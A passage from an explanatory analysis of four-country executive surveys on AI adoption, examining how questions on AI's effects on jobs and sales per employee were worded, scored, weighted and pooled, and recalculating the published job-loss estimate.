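|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0 | 28% | 0 |
| Up to 1 hour a week | 0.5 | 41% | 0.205 |
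| 1 to 5 hours a week | 3 | 24% | 0.72 |
| More than 5 hours a week | 7.5 | 7% | 0.525 |
| Total | | 100% | 1.45 |

The overall average of 1.45 hours rounds to the published figure of about 1.5. It includes people who never use AI, and without them it would be about two hours. The most common answer was still "up to 1 hour".

The least certain number is the 7.5 hours for the top group, because that answer has no upper limit. The 7% of executives who chose it account for more than a third of the average. If they used AI for 15 hours a week, the overall average would be about two hours instead of 1.5.

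The average also depends on who answers. In the UK, 15% of chief executives used AI for more than five hours a week, compared with 3% of finance chiefs. The same scoring gives averages of about 2.1 hours a week for chief executives and 1.2 for finance chiefs.

### The effects on jobs and sales

The best-known results come from two pairs of questions. Executives judged how "the adoption of artificial intelligence technologies" had affected the number of employees in their business over the past three years, and how they expected it to do so over the next three. They then did the same for "the volume of sales per employee", the study's measure of productivity. Each time they chose from five answers:

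- a large positive impact, of more than 5%
- a small positive impact, of less than 5%
- no impact
- a small negative impact, of less than 5%
- a large negative impact, of more than 5%

These questions are much harder than the ones about use. To answer them properly, an executive has to imagine how the same firm would have done without AI, which company records don't show. Suppose a company had 200 employees three years ago and has 190 now. If it would have had 194 without AI, then AI reduced employment by about 2% and the right answer is a small negative impact, but if it would have shrunk to 190 anyway, the right answer is no impact.

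The effect can also be negative at a growing firm, if AI leads it to hire fewer people than it otherwise would. In January 2026, the Bank of England asked some British executives who expected AI to reduce employment how this would happen, and they attributed about two-thirds of the reduction to lower hiring rather than more people leaving. The Bank put this question to only half of that month's firms, or about a sixth of the UK sample, and only if they expected cuts, so the estimate probably comes from around a hundred firms.

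The three-year window starts in the winter of 2022–23, around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it covers almost the whole period in which businesses have had access to modern chatbots. But many firms started using AI much later. In the UK, AI use rose by ten percentage points between the spring of 2025 and the following winter, which suggests that about one in seven of the British firms using AI that winter had started since the spring. Those firms had little time to see any effect.

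The "nine in ten" figures also include firms that don't use AI. If all of those firms reported no impact, about 13% of the firms that do use AI reported an effect on employment, and about 16% reported an effect on productivity. A large majority of users still reported no effect on each, but that majority is smaller than nine in ten.

The question refers to "the adoption" of AI without specifying whether this means adoption by the respondent's own firm. An executive at a translation agency that uses no AI but has lost customers to ChatGPT could reasonably report a negative effect on the agency's employment, while another in the same position might answer "no impact" because the agency hasn't adopted AI.

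### How the German questions differed

The German questionnaire, which the Bundesbank has published in English, departs from the wording in the paper in several places:

| | Wording in *Firm Data on AI* | German questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Middle answer on effects | No impact | "No significant impact" |
| Large effect | More than 5% | 5% or more |
| Productivity | "Volume of sales per employee" | "Sales per employee" |
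| Who judges past effects | No restriction mentioned | Only firms that use AI now |
| Who judges future effects | No restriction mentioned | Only firms that use AI now or expect to within three years |

Some of the small differences may come from translation. But the wording "no significant impact" could have added to Germany's high share of firms reporting no effect, because an executive who has noticed a slight effect can more comfortably choose it than "no impact".

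The restriction on who answers is more important. About 35% of German firms did not use AI, so they never saw the question about past effects, and Yotzov and colleagues don't explain how they counted these firms. They may have counted them as reporting no impact, which would be reasonable. If they left them out, the published German shares reporting no effect, 95% for employment and 91% for productivity, cover only AI users, and the shares for all German firms would be about 97% and 94%. Correcting for this would raise the four-country figures by only about one percentage point, which would not change the main result.

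The restriction also makes clear whose adoption counts, at least for past effects. For example, a German translation agency that used no AI could not have reported losing business to AI.

The Bundesbank asked German executives about generative AI (tools that create text, images or other content) and their personal use of AI before showing them the list of technologies. These questions may have reminded some executives of AI they would otherwise have forgotten to tick. The Bundesbank also asked how AI had affected the firm's investment, but *Firm Data on AI* doesn't cover those answers.

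One of the earlier questions used a much finer scale. Firms using generative AI estimated how it had changed their labour productivity and staffing in 2025, with separate answers for changes of 1–2%, 3–5% and 6% or more. The results could help show how many small effects the five-answer version misses.

### When the surveys ran

The teams collected the answers over about three months:

- **United States:** November 2025. Under the panel's usual timetable, the survey would have opened on 10 November.
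- **Australia:** 1 to 8 December 2025.
- **United Kingdom:** November 2025 to January 2026.
- **Germany:** January 2026.

The British survey took longer because the Bank of England seems to have sent the AI questions to a different third of the panel each month. In a June 2026 talk, Yotzov and colleagues put the UK sample at about 2,000 firms. The Bank's *Monthly Decision Maker Panel data* (2026) reports 2,064 responses to the January survey alone, which ran from 9 to 23 January. Most of the firms that replied in January must therefore have received the AI questions in November or December, or not at all.

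The same talk gives about 1,100 firms for the US, 600 for Australia and 2,700 for Germany. The German number is slightly higher than the paper's 2,500, and neither source explains the difference.

The countries were surveyed up to two months apart, which has only a small effect on comparisons. At the rate British use was growing, two months would add about two percentage points. American firms answered first and still had the highest rate of use, so asking everyone at the same time would probably have widened their lead.

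### Earlier and later rounds

The UK was the only country where executives had answered the same questions before. Between the first UK round, in February to April 2025, and the second, the following winter, the share of executives who never used AI fell from 45% to 25%, and average personal use rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours a week. The productivity gain they expected over three years rose from 1.5% to 1.9%, and the cut in employment they expected grew from 0.8% to 1.4%. Because these forecasts changed so much in under a year, they are better read as opinions at the time of the survey than as settled estimates.

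The German panel's earlier questions about AI were different. In late 2024, the Bundesbank found that 60% of firms expected to use AI at some point in the next five years. In January 2026, about 65% reported already using it. Part of that increase may come from listing technologies, which reminds people of uses that a general question might not. The two figures are also weighted differently.

The Bundesbank's spring 2025 results are harder to reconcile with the four-country study. Among German firms that had used generative AI in 2024, 46% reported that it had raised their labour productivity that year. In the four-country survey in January 2026, only 9% of German firms reported any effect on sales per employee over three years, which is about 14% of AI users if the 9% refers to all firms. Because the four-country survey covered a longer period, a larger share of firms should have reported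 an effect.

The difference between "labour productivity" and "sales per employee" probably explains part of the gap. If staff finish their reports in half the time but the firm sells the same amount with the same number of people, an executive could report higher labour productivity and unchanged sales per employee. The groups of firms and the weights also differed, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of wording alone. Still, the gap suggests that "no impact on productivity" in the 2026 study is compatible with many firms finding AI useful.

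According to the June talk, the next twice-yearly round was planned for May to July 2026, with Canada, Mexico, South Africa and South Korea added. The Bundesbank's questionnaire for April to June included no AI questions (Bundesbank 2026), so German firms could only have taken part in July. Adding four countries would change the pooled average even if no firm changed its answers, so comparisons with the first round will need to use only the original four.

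## How productivity was defined and turned into a percentage

Yotzov and colleagues turned executives' judgements about "the volume of sales per employee" into percentages by assigning a number to each of the five possible answers and averaging the numbers. This gave a gain of 0.29% over the past three years and an expected gain of 1.44% over the next three. Both figures depend on how executives understood the question and on the numbers assigned to the answers.

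### How sales per employee differs from other measures

The word "volume" means that a price rise alone shouldn't count as a productivity gain. But a firm's accounts show revenue, and a business with hundreds of products has no single count of what it sells, so some executives probably thought of revenue per employee instead.

Take an invented firm that makes desks. It has 100 employees, who each work 1,600 hours a year, and it sells 10,000 desks a year at £1,000 each. It spends £4 million on materials and services from other companies. Its *value added*, which is revenue minus the cost of what it buys in, is therefore £6 million. The table shows how four common measures of productivity respond to three changes:

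| | Revenue per employee | Sales volume per employee | Value added per employee | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | £100,000 | 100 desks | £60,000 | 6.25 desks per 100 hours |
| Prices and bought-in costs rise by 5% | +5% | No change | +5% | No change |
| A contractor takes over the work of 20 employees for £1.2 million | +25% | +25% | No change | +25% |
| Staff move to a four-day week and make as many desks as before | No change | No change | No change | +25% |

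The value added figures are in current prices. After an adjustment for inflation, the 5% gain in the first case would disappear.

AI software can have the same effect as the contractor. If the firm replaced 20 employees with software and sold as many desks as before, its sales per employee would rise by 25% however much the software cost. Value added per employee would rise only if the software cost less than £1.2 million a year.

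Some benefits of AI wouldn't affect any of the four measures. Staff might finish their paperwork sooner and use the time saved to check orders more carefully, while the firm's sales, workforce and hours stay the same. Making a better desk and selling it at the same price wouldn't affect the measures either, unless someone adjusted the sales volume for quality.

Press reports didn't always make clear which measure the study used. People Matters, a human-resources news site, defined productivity as "sales generated per employee", which is close but omits "volume". ITPro's *CEOs aren't seeing any AI productivity gains* gave the 89% and 1.4% figures without defining productivity. It also cited other research as predicting a "total factor productivity gain of 1.5 percentage points over a decade" (total factor productivity compares output with labour and capital together). In their March version,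 Yotzov and colleagues cite a forecast of 1.5 points *a year* for labour productivity and an estimate of at most 0.66% over ten years for total factor productivity. ITPro seems to have mixed up the two.

AI News referred to AI's "measured impact", which makes the results sound more like calculations than they are. The Week used more accurate wording when it quoted The Register as reporting that executives "detect no discernible impact".

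### Other productivity measures in the same paper

In their abstract, Yotzov and colleagues report that "more productive firms" use AI more and that most executives saw no impact on productivity. These two statements rest on different measures. To describe the firms, the authors calculated productivity from financial data:

- **United Kingdom:** value added per employee, adjusted for inflation, from each firm's latest accounts.
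- **United States:** sales revenue per employee, adjusted for inflation.
- **Growth in the UK:** the growth of real sales minus the growth of employment. If a firm's real sales grew by 5% and its workforce by 2%, its productivity grew by 3%.

In the British data, AI use is about four percentage points higher for each doubling of value added per employee. The difference falls to about two points among firms of similar size, pay and age in the same industry.

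The growth measure is the closest to the survey question because it also tracks the volume of sales per employee. British firms whose productivity grew one percentage point faster in 2025 were about 0.2 percentage points more likely to use AI. This doesn't show that AI caused the growth, since sales per employee can rise for many reasons and a firm that is doing well may have more money to spend on AI. Firms with faster productivity growth in 2025 didn't expect clearly larger gains from AI than other firms.

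### How five answers became an average

Yotzov and colleagues scored a small effect, of less than 5%, as 2.5% and a large effect, of more than 5%, as 7.5%, with a minus sign for losses. They scored "no impact" as zero. The expected gain of 1.44% can be roughly reproduced from the published shares:

| Expected effect on sales per employee | Score | Share of executives | Contribution to the average |
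|---|---|---|---|
| Large gain | +7.5% | 12% | 0.90 points |
| Small gain | +2.5% | 25% | 0.63 points |
| No impact | 0 | 60% | 0 |
| Loss, assuming all are small | −2.5% | 3% | −0.08 points |
| Total | | 100% | 1.45% |

The 12% of executives who expected a large gain contribute more to the average than the 25% who expected a small one, so the average depends heavily on the score for a large gain. That score is also less certain than the score for a small gain. A small gain must lie between zero and 5%, and its score of 2.5% is the midpoint. A large gain has no upper limit, and "Firm Data on AI" doesn't explain the choice of 7.5%.

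Other scores give quite different averages from the same answers:

| Score for a small effect | Score for a large effect | Average expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 7.5% | 1.1% |
| **2.5%** | **7.5%** | **1.45%** |
| 2.5% | 10% | 1.75% |
| 2.5% | 15% | 2.35% |

The average could be as low as about 0.5%, if nearly all the small gains were close to zero and all the large ones only just above 5%. It has no upper limit. The margins of error in the authors' charts reflect only chance variation in which firms answered, not the choice of scores.

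The direction of the result is much more certain than its size, since 37% of executives expected a gain and only about 3% expected a loss. Comparisons are also more reliable than the averages, because "Firm Data on AI" used the same scores for every country and both periods. The comparisons could still mislead if, for example, a typical "large" gain was 6% in one country and 12% in another.

### Where a gain of half a percent would go

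An executive whose firm had gained 0.5% from AI should have chosen "small positive impact", according to the question's wording, but many would probably have chosen "no impact". At the desk firm, a gain of 0.5% is 50 extra desks a year, or about one a week. Orders vary by more than that for other reasons, so few managers would notice the gain, let alone attribute it to AI.

An executive who did choose "small positive impact" would overstate the gain instead, because the authors would count 0.5% as 2.5%. Suppose AI had raised sales per employee by exactly 0.5% at every firm. The survey average would be correct only if one executive in five reported a small gain and the rest reported no impact. If nobody reported a gain, the average would be zero, and if half did, it would be 1.25%.

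This matters most for the realised effect, because 89% of the answers were "no impact". If each of those firms had gained 0.5% over the three years, the average would be about 0.7%, more than twice the published 0.29%. There is no evidence that they did, but the survey couldn't rule it out, so "no impact" is best read as "no impact large enough for the executive to notice".

### Results by country

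| | Four countries | United States | United Kingdom | Germany | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executives reporting no effect on productivity over the past three years | 89% | 91% | 89% | 91% | 79% |
| Realised effect on sales per employee | +0.29% | +0.24% | +0.29% | +0.24% | +0.49% |
| Expected effect on sales per employee | +1.44% | +2.25% | +1.86% | +0.87% | +0.92% |

The realised gain is about 0.1% a year, and the expected gain is just under 0.5% a year. Yotzov and colleagues consider the expected gain sizeable after a long period of weak productivity growth in many rich countries.

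The US, the UK and Germany had almost the same realised gain, but their executives had very different expectations. American executives expected a gain more than two and a half times as large as German executives did. Australia had the largest realised gain, but that figure is less reliable because of doubts about how its panel was recruited.

UK executives in information and communications reported the largest realised gain, 0.8%, followed by those in professional and scientific firms, with 0.5%. The average in construction was close to zero. Executives in information and communications also expected the largest gain, 2.8%, compared with 0.7% in construction. These differences are plausible because current AI tools are more useful for writing, coding and analysis than for building work.

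### How the authors calculated the effect on output

The abstract lists a 0.8% rise in output among the executives' predictions, but the survey didn't ask about output. Yotzov and colleagues calculated the figure by adding the effect on sales per employee to the effect on employment. A firm's output equals its output per employee multiplied by its number of employees, and for small changes the percentages can simply be added:

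| Expected effect over three years | Four countries | United States | United Kingdom | Germany | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales per employee | +1.44% | +2.25% | +1.86% | +0.87% | +0.92% |
| Employment | −0.68% | −1.19% | −1.36% | −0.06% | +0.05% |
| Implied output | +0.76% | +1.06% | +0.50% | +0.81% | +0.96% |

The same sum gives a realised effect on output of 0.28% across the four countries.

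British executives expected the second-largest productivity gain, 1.86%, but the UK has the smallest implied rise in output. Most of the gain would come from selling about the same amount with fewer people. If a firm cuts its workforce by 1.36% and sells as much as before, its sales per employee rise by about 1.4%, so only about 0.5 points of the gain would come from higher sales.

The implied rise in output depends on the scores for both questions, so it is less certain than either score. It also isn't a forecast of economic growth, because a firm's sales include the cost of what it buys from other firms, while gross domestic product (GDP) counts only value added.

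### A survey that asked about productivity in two ways

A second survey, run at almost the same time, from November 2025 to January 2026, shows how much the choice of measure can matter. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of nearly 750 American financial executives, mostly finance chiefs. Most of them belong to the panel of The CFO Survey, which Duke University runs with the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta. Brent Meyer of the Atlanta Fed co-wrote both this paper and *Firm Data on AI*.

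The executives estimated how AI had affected their business over the past 12 months, including its output per worker, revenue and total employment. Baslandze and colleagues could therefore compare two measures of the productivity gain. The *reported* gain is the executive's direct answer about output per worker. The *implied* gain is the effect on revenue minus the effect on employment, which gives the change in revenue per worker.

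Suppose an executive answers that AI raised output per worker by between 5.1% and 10%, raised revenue by between 1% and 5%, and made "little to no change" to employment. Baslandze and colleagues use the middle of each range, so this firm has a reported gain of 7.5% and an implied gain of 3%.

On average, the reported gains were much larger:

| | 2025 | Expected for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported gain in output per worker | 1.8% | 3.0% |
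| Gain implied by revenue and employment | 0.6% | 1.8% |

Weighting the answers to match the wider economy barely changes these figures. The gap also remains when each range is scored at its lower or upper end instead of its middle, so the choice of scores doesn't explain it. Baslandze and colleagues revised the paper in May 2026, with a slightly smaller sample of 734 executives. The *Internet Appendix* to that version gives the same four averages.

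These averages don't show how common "no change" was. In 2025, the median reported gain and the median implied gain were both zero. For 2026, the median executive expected output per worker to rise by 3%, but the median implied gain was still zero. So many finance chiefs expected AI to make their staff more productive without raising revenue per worker.

The answers about other effects in 2025 help show what the executives had in mind:

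| Average effect of AI in 2025 | Firms with fewer than 500 employees | Firms with 500 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Speed or accuracy of decisions | +2.1% | +1.6% |
| Output per worker | +1.7% | +2.1% |
| Time spent on higher-value tasks | +1.5% | +1.2% |
| Customer satisfaction or retention | +0.8% | +0.9% |
| Revenue | +0.5% | +1.0% |

Executives saw larger improvements in how people worked than in what the firm earned. Baslandze and colleagues think executives took "productivity" to include smoother workflows and faster completion of tasks, as well as revenue per worker. They suggest revenue hadn't caught up because sales take time to respond and revenue doesn't yet reflect improvements in quality.

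The paper's evidence for a delay is that the reported gain for 2025 is about the same as the implied gain for 2026, both overall and in each of the four broad sectors studied. This fits a one-year lag, but the 2026 figure is a forecast by the same executives in the same questionnaire, so it shows only that they expected revenue to catch up.

There is less evidence on quality. The researchers added a question about product quality late in the survey, and the *Codebook* for the data notes only 42 responses to it. Better quality may well be part of the explanation, but so few responses can't show how large a part.

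The gap could also have other causes. Some of the time AI saves may never lead to extra sales, because staff spend it on other work or the firm has no more customers to serve. Competition may force firms to pass on their savings through lower prices, so they could sell more without earning more. Executives may also overestimate how much AI has helped, and Baslandze and colleagues acknowledge that optimism can affect the answers.

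The firms' reasons for investing in AI support the idea that the two measures capture different things. Among firms that had invested, those that considered better decision-making and management an important reason reported productivity gains about 1.1 percentage points larger in 2025, but their implied gains were no larger. Firms that wanted to reach or serve customers better had implied gains about 0.8 points larger, but their reported gains were no different. These are correlations, and the result for customers weakens when larger firms are given more weight. Still, they suggest that executives' answers about output per worker reflect faster internal work, while revenue reflects success in winning customers.

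The question in *Firm Data on AI* is closer to the implied measure, since both concern sales per worker. Executives who saw AI save time but not increase sales could report a gain in The CFO Survey and "no impact" in the four-country survey. The same difference could arise with the Bundesbank's earlier question about labour productivity.

The choice of measure doesn't explain all the difference between the two surveys. American executives in the four-country study put the gain in sales per employee at 0.24% over three years, while the implied gain in The CFO Survey was 0.6% in 2025 alone. Scoring may explain some of this gap, because Baslandze and colleagues count a gain of 1–5% as 3% and one of more than 10% as 15%. Their implied measure also uses revenue, which rises if AI helps a firm charge higher prices. The two surveys also drew on different groups of firms. Baslandze and colleagues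 conclude that the results broadly agree, with small effects so far and larger ones to come. The overall pattern is indeed similar, but the size of the gain depends heavily on how the question is asked.

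## How the answers were weighted and combined

Yotzov and colleagues weighted each answer in the US, UK and German surveys by employment, so larger firms counted for more, but left the Australian answers unweighted. They then averaged the four countries' results in proportion to the number of responses from each survey. Weighting by employment raises the estimated share of firms using AI. Averaging by number of responses pulls the combined forecasts towards those of German executives, who expected the smallest productivity gain and almost no change in jobs.

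### What employment weighting does

In an invented economy, one large firm has 410 employees and nine small firms have 10 employees each. The large firm and two of the small ones use AI. Only the large firm expects AI to reduce its workforce, by 2.5%.

| | Each firm counts once | Each firm counts by its employees |
|---|---|---|
| Share using AI | 30% (3 of 10 firms) | 86% (firms with 430 of 500 employees) |
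| Average expected effect on employment | −0.25% | −2.05% |
| Jobs lost if that average applies to all 500 workers | 1.25 | 10.25 |

The large firm expects to lose 2.5% of its 410 jobs, or 10.25 jobs. So only the employment-weighted average gives the right total, which is a good reason to use employment weights for job forecasts.

For AI use, both percentages are correct. The 30% is the share of firms that use AI, and the 86% is the share of employees who work at those firms. The 86% is not the share of employees who use AI themselves, because all 410 employees of the large firm count toward it even if only one of them has ever used AI.

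The published adoption rates are weighted by employment, except in Australia, so the American figure of 78% means that about 78% of workers are at firms that use AI. A Federal Reserve staff note describes the figure this way, according to TechInformed, but the Atlanta Fed (2026) wrote that "78 percent of US firms are using it". The NBER likewise describes the four-country figure as "69 percent of businesses".

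A plain count of firms would almost certainly give a lower figure, because large firms use AI more. Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* gives official figures showing that between 17% and 20% of all American businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, compared with around 37% of those with at least 250 employees. Weighting the Census answers by employment would probably not raise the share much above 37%, so weighting can explain only about a third of the gap between the Census figure and the Atlanta Fed's 78%.

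The British data give an idea of how much the weights matter within the study. In their regression tables, Yotzov and colleagues report averages for 2,793 UK firms, apparently without weights. This sample combines the winter answers with earlier ones from firms that had replied only in the spring of 2025. Mixing the published weighted results in roughly the same proportions allows a comparison:

| UK firms, spring and winter answers combined | Apparently unweighted | Employment-weighted (approximate) |
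|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 64% | 68% |
| Expected effect on employment | −0.9% | −1.2% |
| Expected effect on productivity | +1.7% | +1.8% |

Weighting seems to raise measured AI use by four or five percentage points and the expected job cuts by about a third, but it hardly changes the productivity forecast. This fits the pattern by firm size. A British firm with 1,000 employees expected an employment cut about 0.4 percentage points larger than a firm with 100 did, but a productivity gain only about 0.1 points larger.

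"Firm Data on AI" weights the executives' own use of AI in the same way, which is harder to justify. The average of 1.5 hours a week gives more weight to executives of large firms, although their personal habits don't directly affect more workers. In the UK, executives at larger firms used AI slightly less, with those at a firm of 1,000 employees using it about a quarter of an hour less a week than those at a firm of 100, so an unweighted average for British executives would probably be a little higher than the published one.

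"Nine in ten executives" is also a weighted result. The executives who reported no effect were at firms employing about nine-tenths of the workers. If large firms were more likely to have noticed an effect, as their bigger forecasts suggest, the unweighted share of executives reporting none would be higher.

Employment weights are better for averaging effects on jobs than effects on productivity. If two firms have the same number of workers, a 1% rise in sales per employee adds more to the economy at a firm that sells £500,000 per worker than at one that sells £50,000. Weighting by sales would account for this difference.

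Yotzov and colleagues don't explain how they built the weights. The simplest method counts a firm with 5,000 employees 50 times as much as one with 100. The user's guide to the UK panel refers to groups defined by industry and two size bands. If Yotzov and colleagues gave every firm in a group the same weight, a firm with 300 employees would count as much as one with 10,000 in the same industry. That would prevent a few very large companies from dominating the results but make the averages a less exact guide to the number of jobs affected.

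"Firm Data on AI" also doesn't explain why it leaves the Australian answers unweighted. If weighting raised Australia's estimated AI use by five points, as it seems to in the UK, the four-country average would rise by only half a point. The missing weights matter more for comparisons between countries, because they may explain part of the gap between Australia's 59% and the higher rates in the other three.

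The *AI Survey Appendix*, which the Richmond Fed publishes for another survey of American executives, distinguishes between two kinds of average. Unweighted results apply to the average firm in the sample. For economy-wide effects, the researchers first adjust the mix of firms to match Census data by sector and size, then weight firms by their share of employment. *Firm Data on AI* would be easier to interpret if it gave an unweighted figure beside each weighted one.

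### How four countries became one average

The response counts from the June 2026 talk by Yotzov and colleagues add up to 6,400, or 6,200 with the paper's lower figure for Germany. Both totals are above the paper's "nearly 6,000", perhaps because some executives skipped individual questions.

The next table uses the lower German count. Its last column is based on approximate employment totals of 164 million people in the US, 34 million in the UK, 46 million in Germany and 15 million in Australia.

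| | Firms using AI | Responses | Share of the pooled average | Share of the four countries' workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 78% | 1,100 | 18% | 63% |
| United Kingdom | 71% | 2,000 | 32% | 13% |
| Germany | 65% | 2,500 | 40% | 18% |
| Australia | 59% | 600 | 10% | 6% |

Multiplying each adoption rate by its share of the responses reproduces the published average:

(0.18 × 78) + (0.32 × 71) + (0.40 × 65) + (0.10 × 59) ≈ 69%

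Averaging by responses gives Germany more than twice the weight of the US, although the US has more than three times as many workers. The result doesn't describe any actual population of firms or workers. Averaging this way makes sense when several samples measure the same thing, because the larger samples are more precise, but these four surveys measure different economies.

The average also depends on the Bundesbank's timetable, because the German answers came from only one of the panel's three groups. If the average had been calculated after all three groups had answered, with 7,500 German responses in total, Germany would have made up two-thirds of it. That larger weight alone would have shrunk the expected cut in employment from 0.7% to about 0.4%.

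Averaging by the number of workers would change some of the main results much more than others:

| | Published, by responses | Recalculated, by workers |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 69% | 74% |
| No effect on employment so far | More than 90% | 90% |
| No effect on productivity so far | 89% | 90% |
| Expected effect on productivity | +1.4% | +1.9% |
| Expected effect on employment | −0.7% | −0.9% |
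| Expected effect on output | +0.8% | +0.9% |

How the countries are combined barely changes the best-known finding, that about nine in ten executives reported no effect from AI. It changes the forecasts more, because American executives expected much larger effects than German executives did.

### Effects on employment by country

On average, executives thought that AI had left employment almost unchanged over the past three years. American and British executives reported small losses, and German and Australian executives reported small gains:

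| | Four countries | United States | United Kingdom | Germany | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect over the past three years | More than 90% | 89% | 89% | 95% | 81% |
| Realised effect on employment | 0.00% | −0.09% | −0.14% | +0.07% | +0.32% |
| Expected effect over the next three years | −0.68% | −1.19% | −1.36% | −0.06% | +0.05% |

A realised average of zero can hide gains and losses that cancel out.

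Across the four countries, 63% of executives expected AI to have no effect on employment over the next three years. Another 18% expected a small cut, 8% expected a large one, and the remaining 11% or so expected an increase. Under the authors' scoring, executives who expected a large cut contribute 0.60 points to the average reduction, while those who expected a small cut contribute 0.45 points, although they are a much larger group. Expected increases offset about a third of this combined reduction.

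In the UK, executives in every industry expected cuts on average. The largest were in wholesale and retail (2.0%) and in accommodation and food (1.8%), compared with 1.2% in finance and insurance and in professional and scientific firms. This order is slightly surprising, because accommodation and food had the lowest rate of AI use of any British industry, at 58%, while finance and professional firms had the highest. Hospitality executives may have been thinking of future uses of AI, such as automated ordering.

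British firms that were already growing expected smaller cuts. For each extra percentage point of employment growth that a firm expected in 2025, its forecast for the effect of AI was about 0.05 points less negative. Growing firms may have more work for the staff whose time AI frees up. Some executives may also have mixed up the effect of AI with their general outlook for the business, since the survey relies on them to separate the two.

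### The figure of 1.75 million jobs

"Firm Data on AI" converts the expected 0.7% cut in employment into "about 1.75 million fewer jobs by 2028". The February version bases this on "over 250 million people in employment" in the four countries, and 0.7% of 250 million is 1.75 million.

The problem is that the 0.7% comes from an average in which the US counts for less than a fifth, while the 250 million is a total in which the US makes up more than three-fifths. Applying each country's own forecast to its own workforce avoids the mismatch. The authors don't make this calculation, and the workforce totals are the same approximate ones as before:

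| | People in work | Expected effect | Change in jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 164 million | −1.19% | −1,950,000 |
| United Kingdom | 34 million | −1.36% | −460,000 |
| Germany | 46 million | −0.06% | −30,000 |
| Australia | 15 million | +0.05% | +10,000 |
| Total | 259 million | −0.94% | −2,430,000 |

The result is about 2.4 million fewer jobs, a loss nearly 40% larger than the published figure. The exact workforce totals matter little, since an error of three million workers in any country would change the result by about 40,000 jobs at most. The US forecast alone implies a larger loss than the published figure for all four countries, and would for any US workforce above about 147 million.

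The 2.4 million figure corrects the authors' sum but shouldn't be read as a better forecast of employment. Both it and the authors' original figure apply the views of business executives to all workers, including civil servants and the self-employed, whom the surveys mostly don't cover. If a fifth of workers were outside the surveys' scope, the corrected figure would drop to about 1.9 million and the original to 1.4 million. Both figures also depend on the percentages the authors assigned to "small" and "large" effects.

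"Fewer jobs" here means fewer than there would have been without AI, so total employment could still grow over the three years.

The forecast also leaves out hiring at new firms. Yotzov and colleagues point out that Americans have started businesses at a much higher rate since 2021 than before the pandemic, and the rate rose further after early 2025. In the February version, they wrote that new firms could make the overall effect "less negative or even positive".

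The forecast also leaves out jobs that higher productivity creates elsewhere in the economy. Suppose a supermarket chain uses AI to run its shops with fewer staff and lowers its prices. Its customers spend some of the savings in restaurants, which hire more waiters. The supermarket's executive would report a cut caused by AI, but the restaurant owners would have no reason to connect their new staff with AI, so the combined answers would include only the lost jobs.

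### What the confidence intervals cover

Yotzov and colleagues chart each average effect with a 90% confidence interval, which allows for chance differences in which firms answered. If the teams repeated the surveys many times with new samples, about 90% of the resulting intervals would contain the average they would get by surveying every eligible firm.

With thousands of responses, these intervals are narrow. For the pooled employment forecast, the published shares imply a margin of about 0.06 percentage points either way if every response counts equally. "Firm Data on AI" doesn't explain how the intervals were calculated, so it is unclear whether they account for the weights, which make an average less precise because a few large firms can dominate it. Statisticians often measure this with an *effective sample size*, the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights.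 In the invented economy of ten firms, it is 500² ÷ (410² + 9 × 10²), or about 1.5, so the weighted average is hardly more reliable than one executive's answer.

The weights in the real surveys are probably much less lopsided. Even if they doubled the margin of error, the interval for the expected cut would run from about 0.57% to 0.79%. Averaging by workers gives a cut of 0.94%, well outside that range, so how the countries are combined matters more than sampling error.

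The intervals also leave out any error that a larger sample wouldn't fix, such as the error that would arise if firms that declined to take part had different experiences with AI, or if executives misunderstood "sales per employee". Most importantly for the forecasts, the intervals measure uncertainty about what executives expected in the winter of 2025–26. If most executives were wrong about AI in the same direction, surveying more of them would narrow the intervals without correcting the error.

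## How the authors checked the quality of the data

To show that the panels are reliable, Yotzov and colleagues compare executives' regular answers about sales and employment with national statistics, the same firms' growth a year later and, in the UK, company accounts. The answers agree well with these measures, but the comparisons don't test what executives said about AI.

### Survey answers and national statistics

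The authors plot about ten years of sales and employment growth from the US and UK panels against national figures. They compare sales with GDP, and employment with data from the payroll company ADP in the US and official payroll data in the UK. They find a similar fit before, during and after the pandemic, and conclude that the surveys are "accurate and representative of macro aggregates over the past decade".

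A note under the charts weakens that conclusion. The authors first adjusted each survey series to have the same mean and variance (a measure of how widely the values swing) as the national one. To do this, they would subtract the survey's average from each value, stretch or shrink what is left until the swings are the right size, and add the national average. An invented example shows the effect:

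| Growth | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National figure | 1% | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Survey | 5% | 8% | 11% | 8% |
| Survey after adjustment | 1% | 2% | 3% | 2% |

This survey overstates growth by six points on average and makes the swings three times too large, yet it matches the other series perfectly after the adjustment. The charts therefore show only whether the two series rise and fall together, not whether their levels agree, so a match is not enough to call a survey accurate.

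Adjusting the data is reasonable because sales include bought-in costs and GDP doesn't, so the two can grow at different rates even if every executive answers correctly. For the UK, Bunn and colleagues also plot the unadjusted series against a measure of spending that includes imports, instead of against GDP. They find a strong match, with some differences in level. The British panel has therefore passed a harder test than the one in *Firm Data on AI*, which has no unadjusted chart for either country.

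The pandemic also makes a close match easier to achieve, because almost any business survey would have shown the collapse of 2020 and the rebound. Years with smaller swings are a better test.

### Forecasts and what happened next

Executives on both panels regularly forecast their firm's sales and employment a year ahead. They describe five scenarios, from the lowest growth they consider realistic to the highest, and give each a probability. Altig and colleagues explain that respondents choose both the growth rates and the probabilities. The forecast is the average of the five growth rates, weighted by their probabilities. If an executive gives a 10% chance to a fall of 5%, 20% to no growth, 40% to growth of 4%, 20% to growth of 8% and 10% to growth of 12%, the forecast is 3.9%.

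Yotzov and colleagues compare these forecasts with the growth that the same firms reported a year later, and fit a straight line to the results. The slope is 0.49 for sales (35,857 observations) and 0.47 for employment (40,717 observations). These results almost certainly come from the UK panel, which had collected around 220,000 questionnaires by mid-2024, about a third of them on sales. The American panel had only about 1,300 members in August 2022 and could hardly have produced so many observations.

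A slope of 0.49 means that if one firm expected sales to grow ten percentage points faster than another did, its sales actually grew about five points faster on average. Perfect forecasts would have a slope of 1. The next table uses a slope of 0.5 and invented firms that expect growth of 4% on average:

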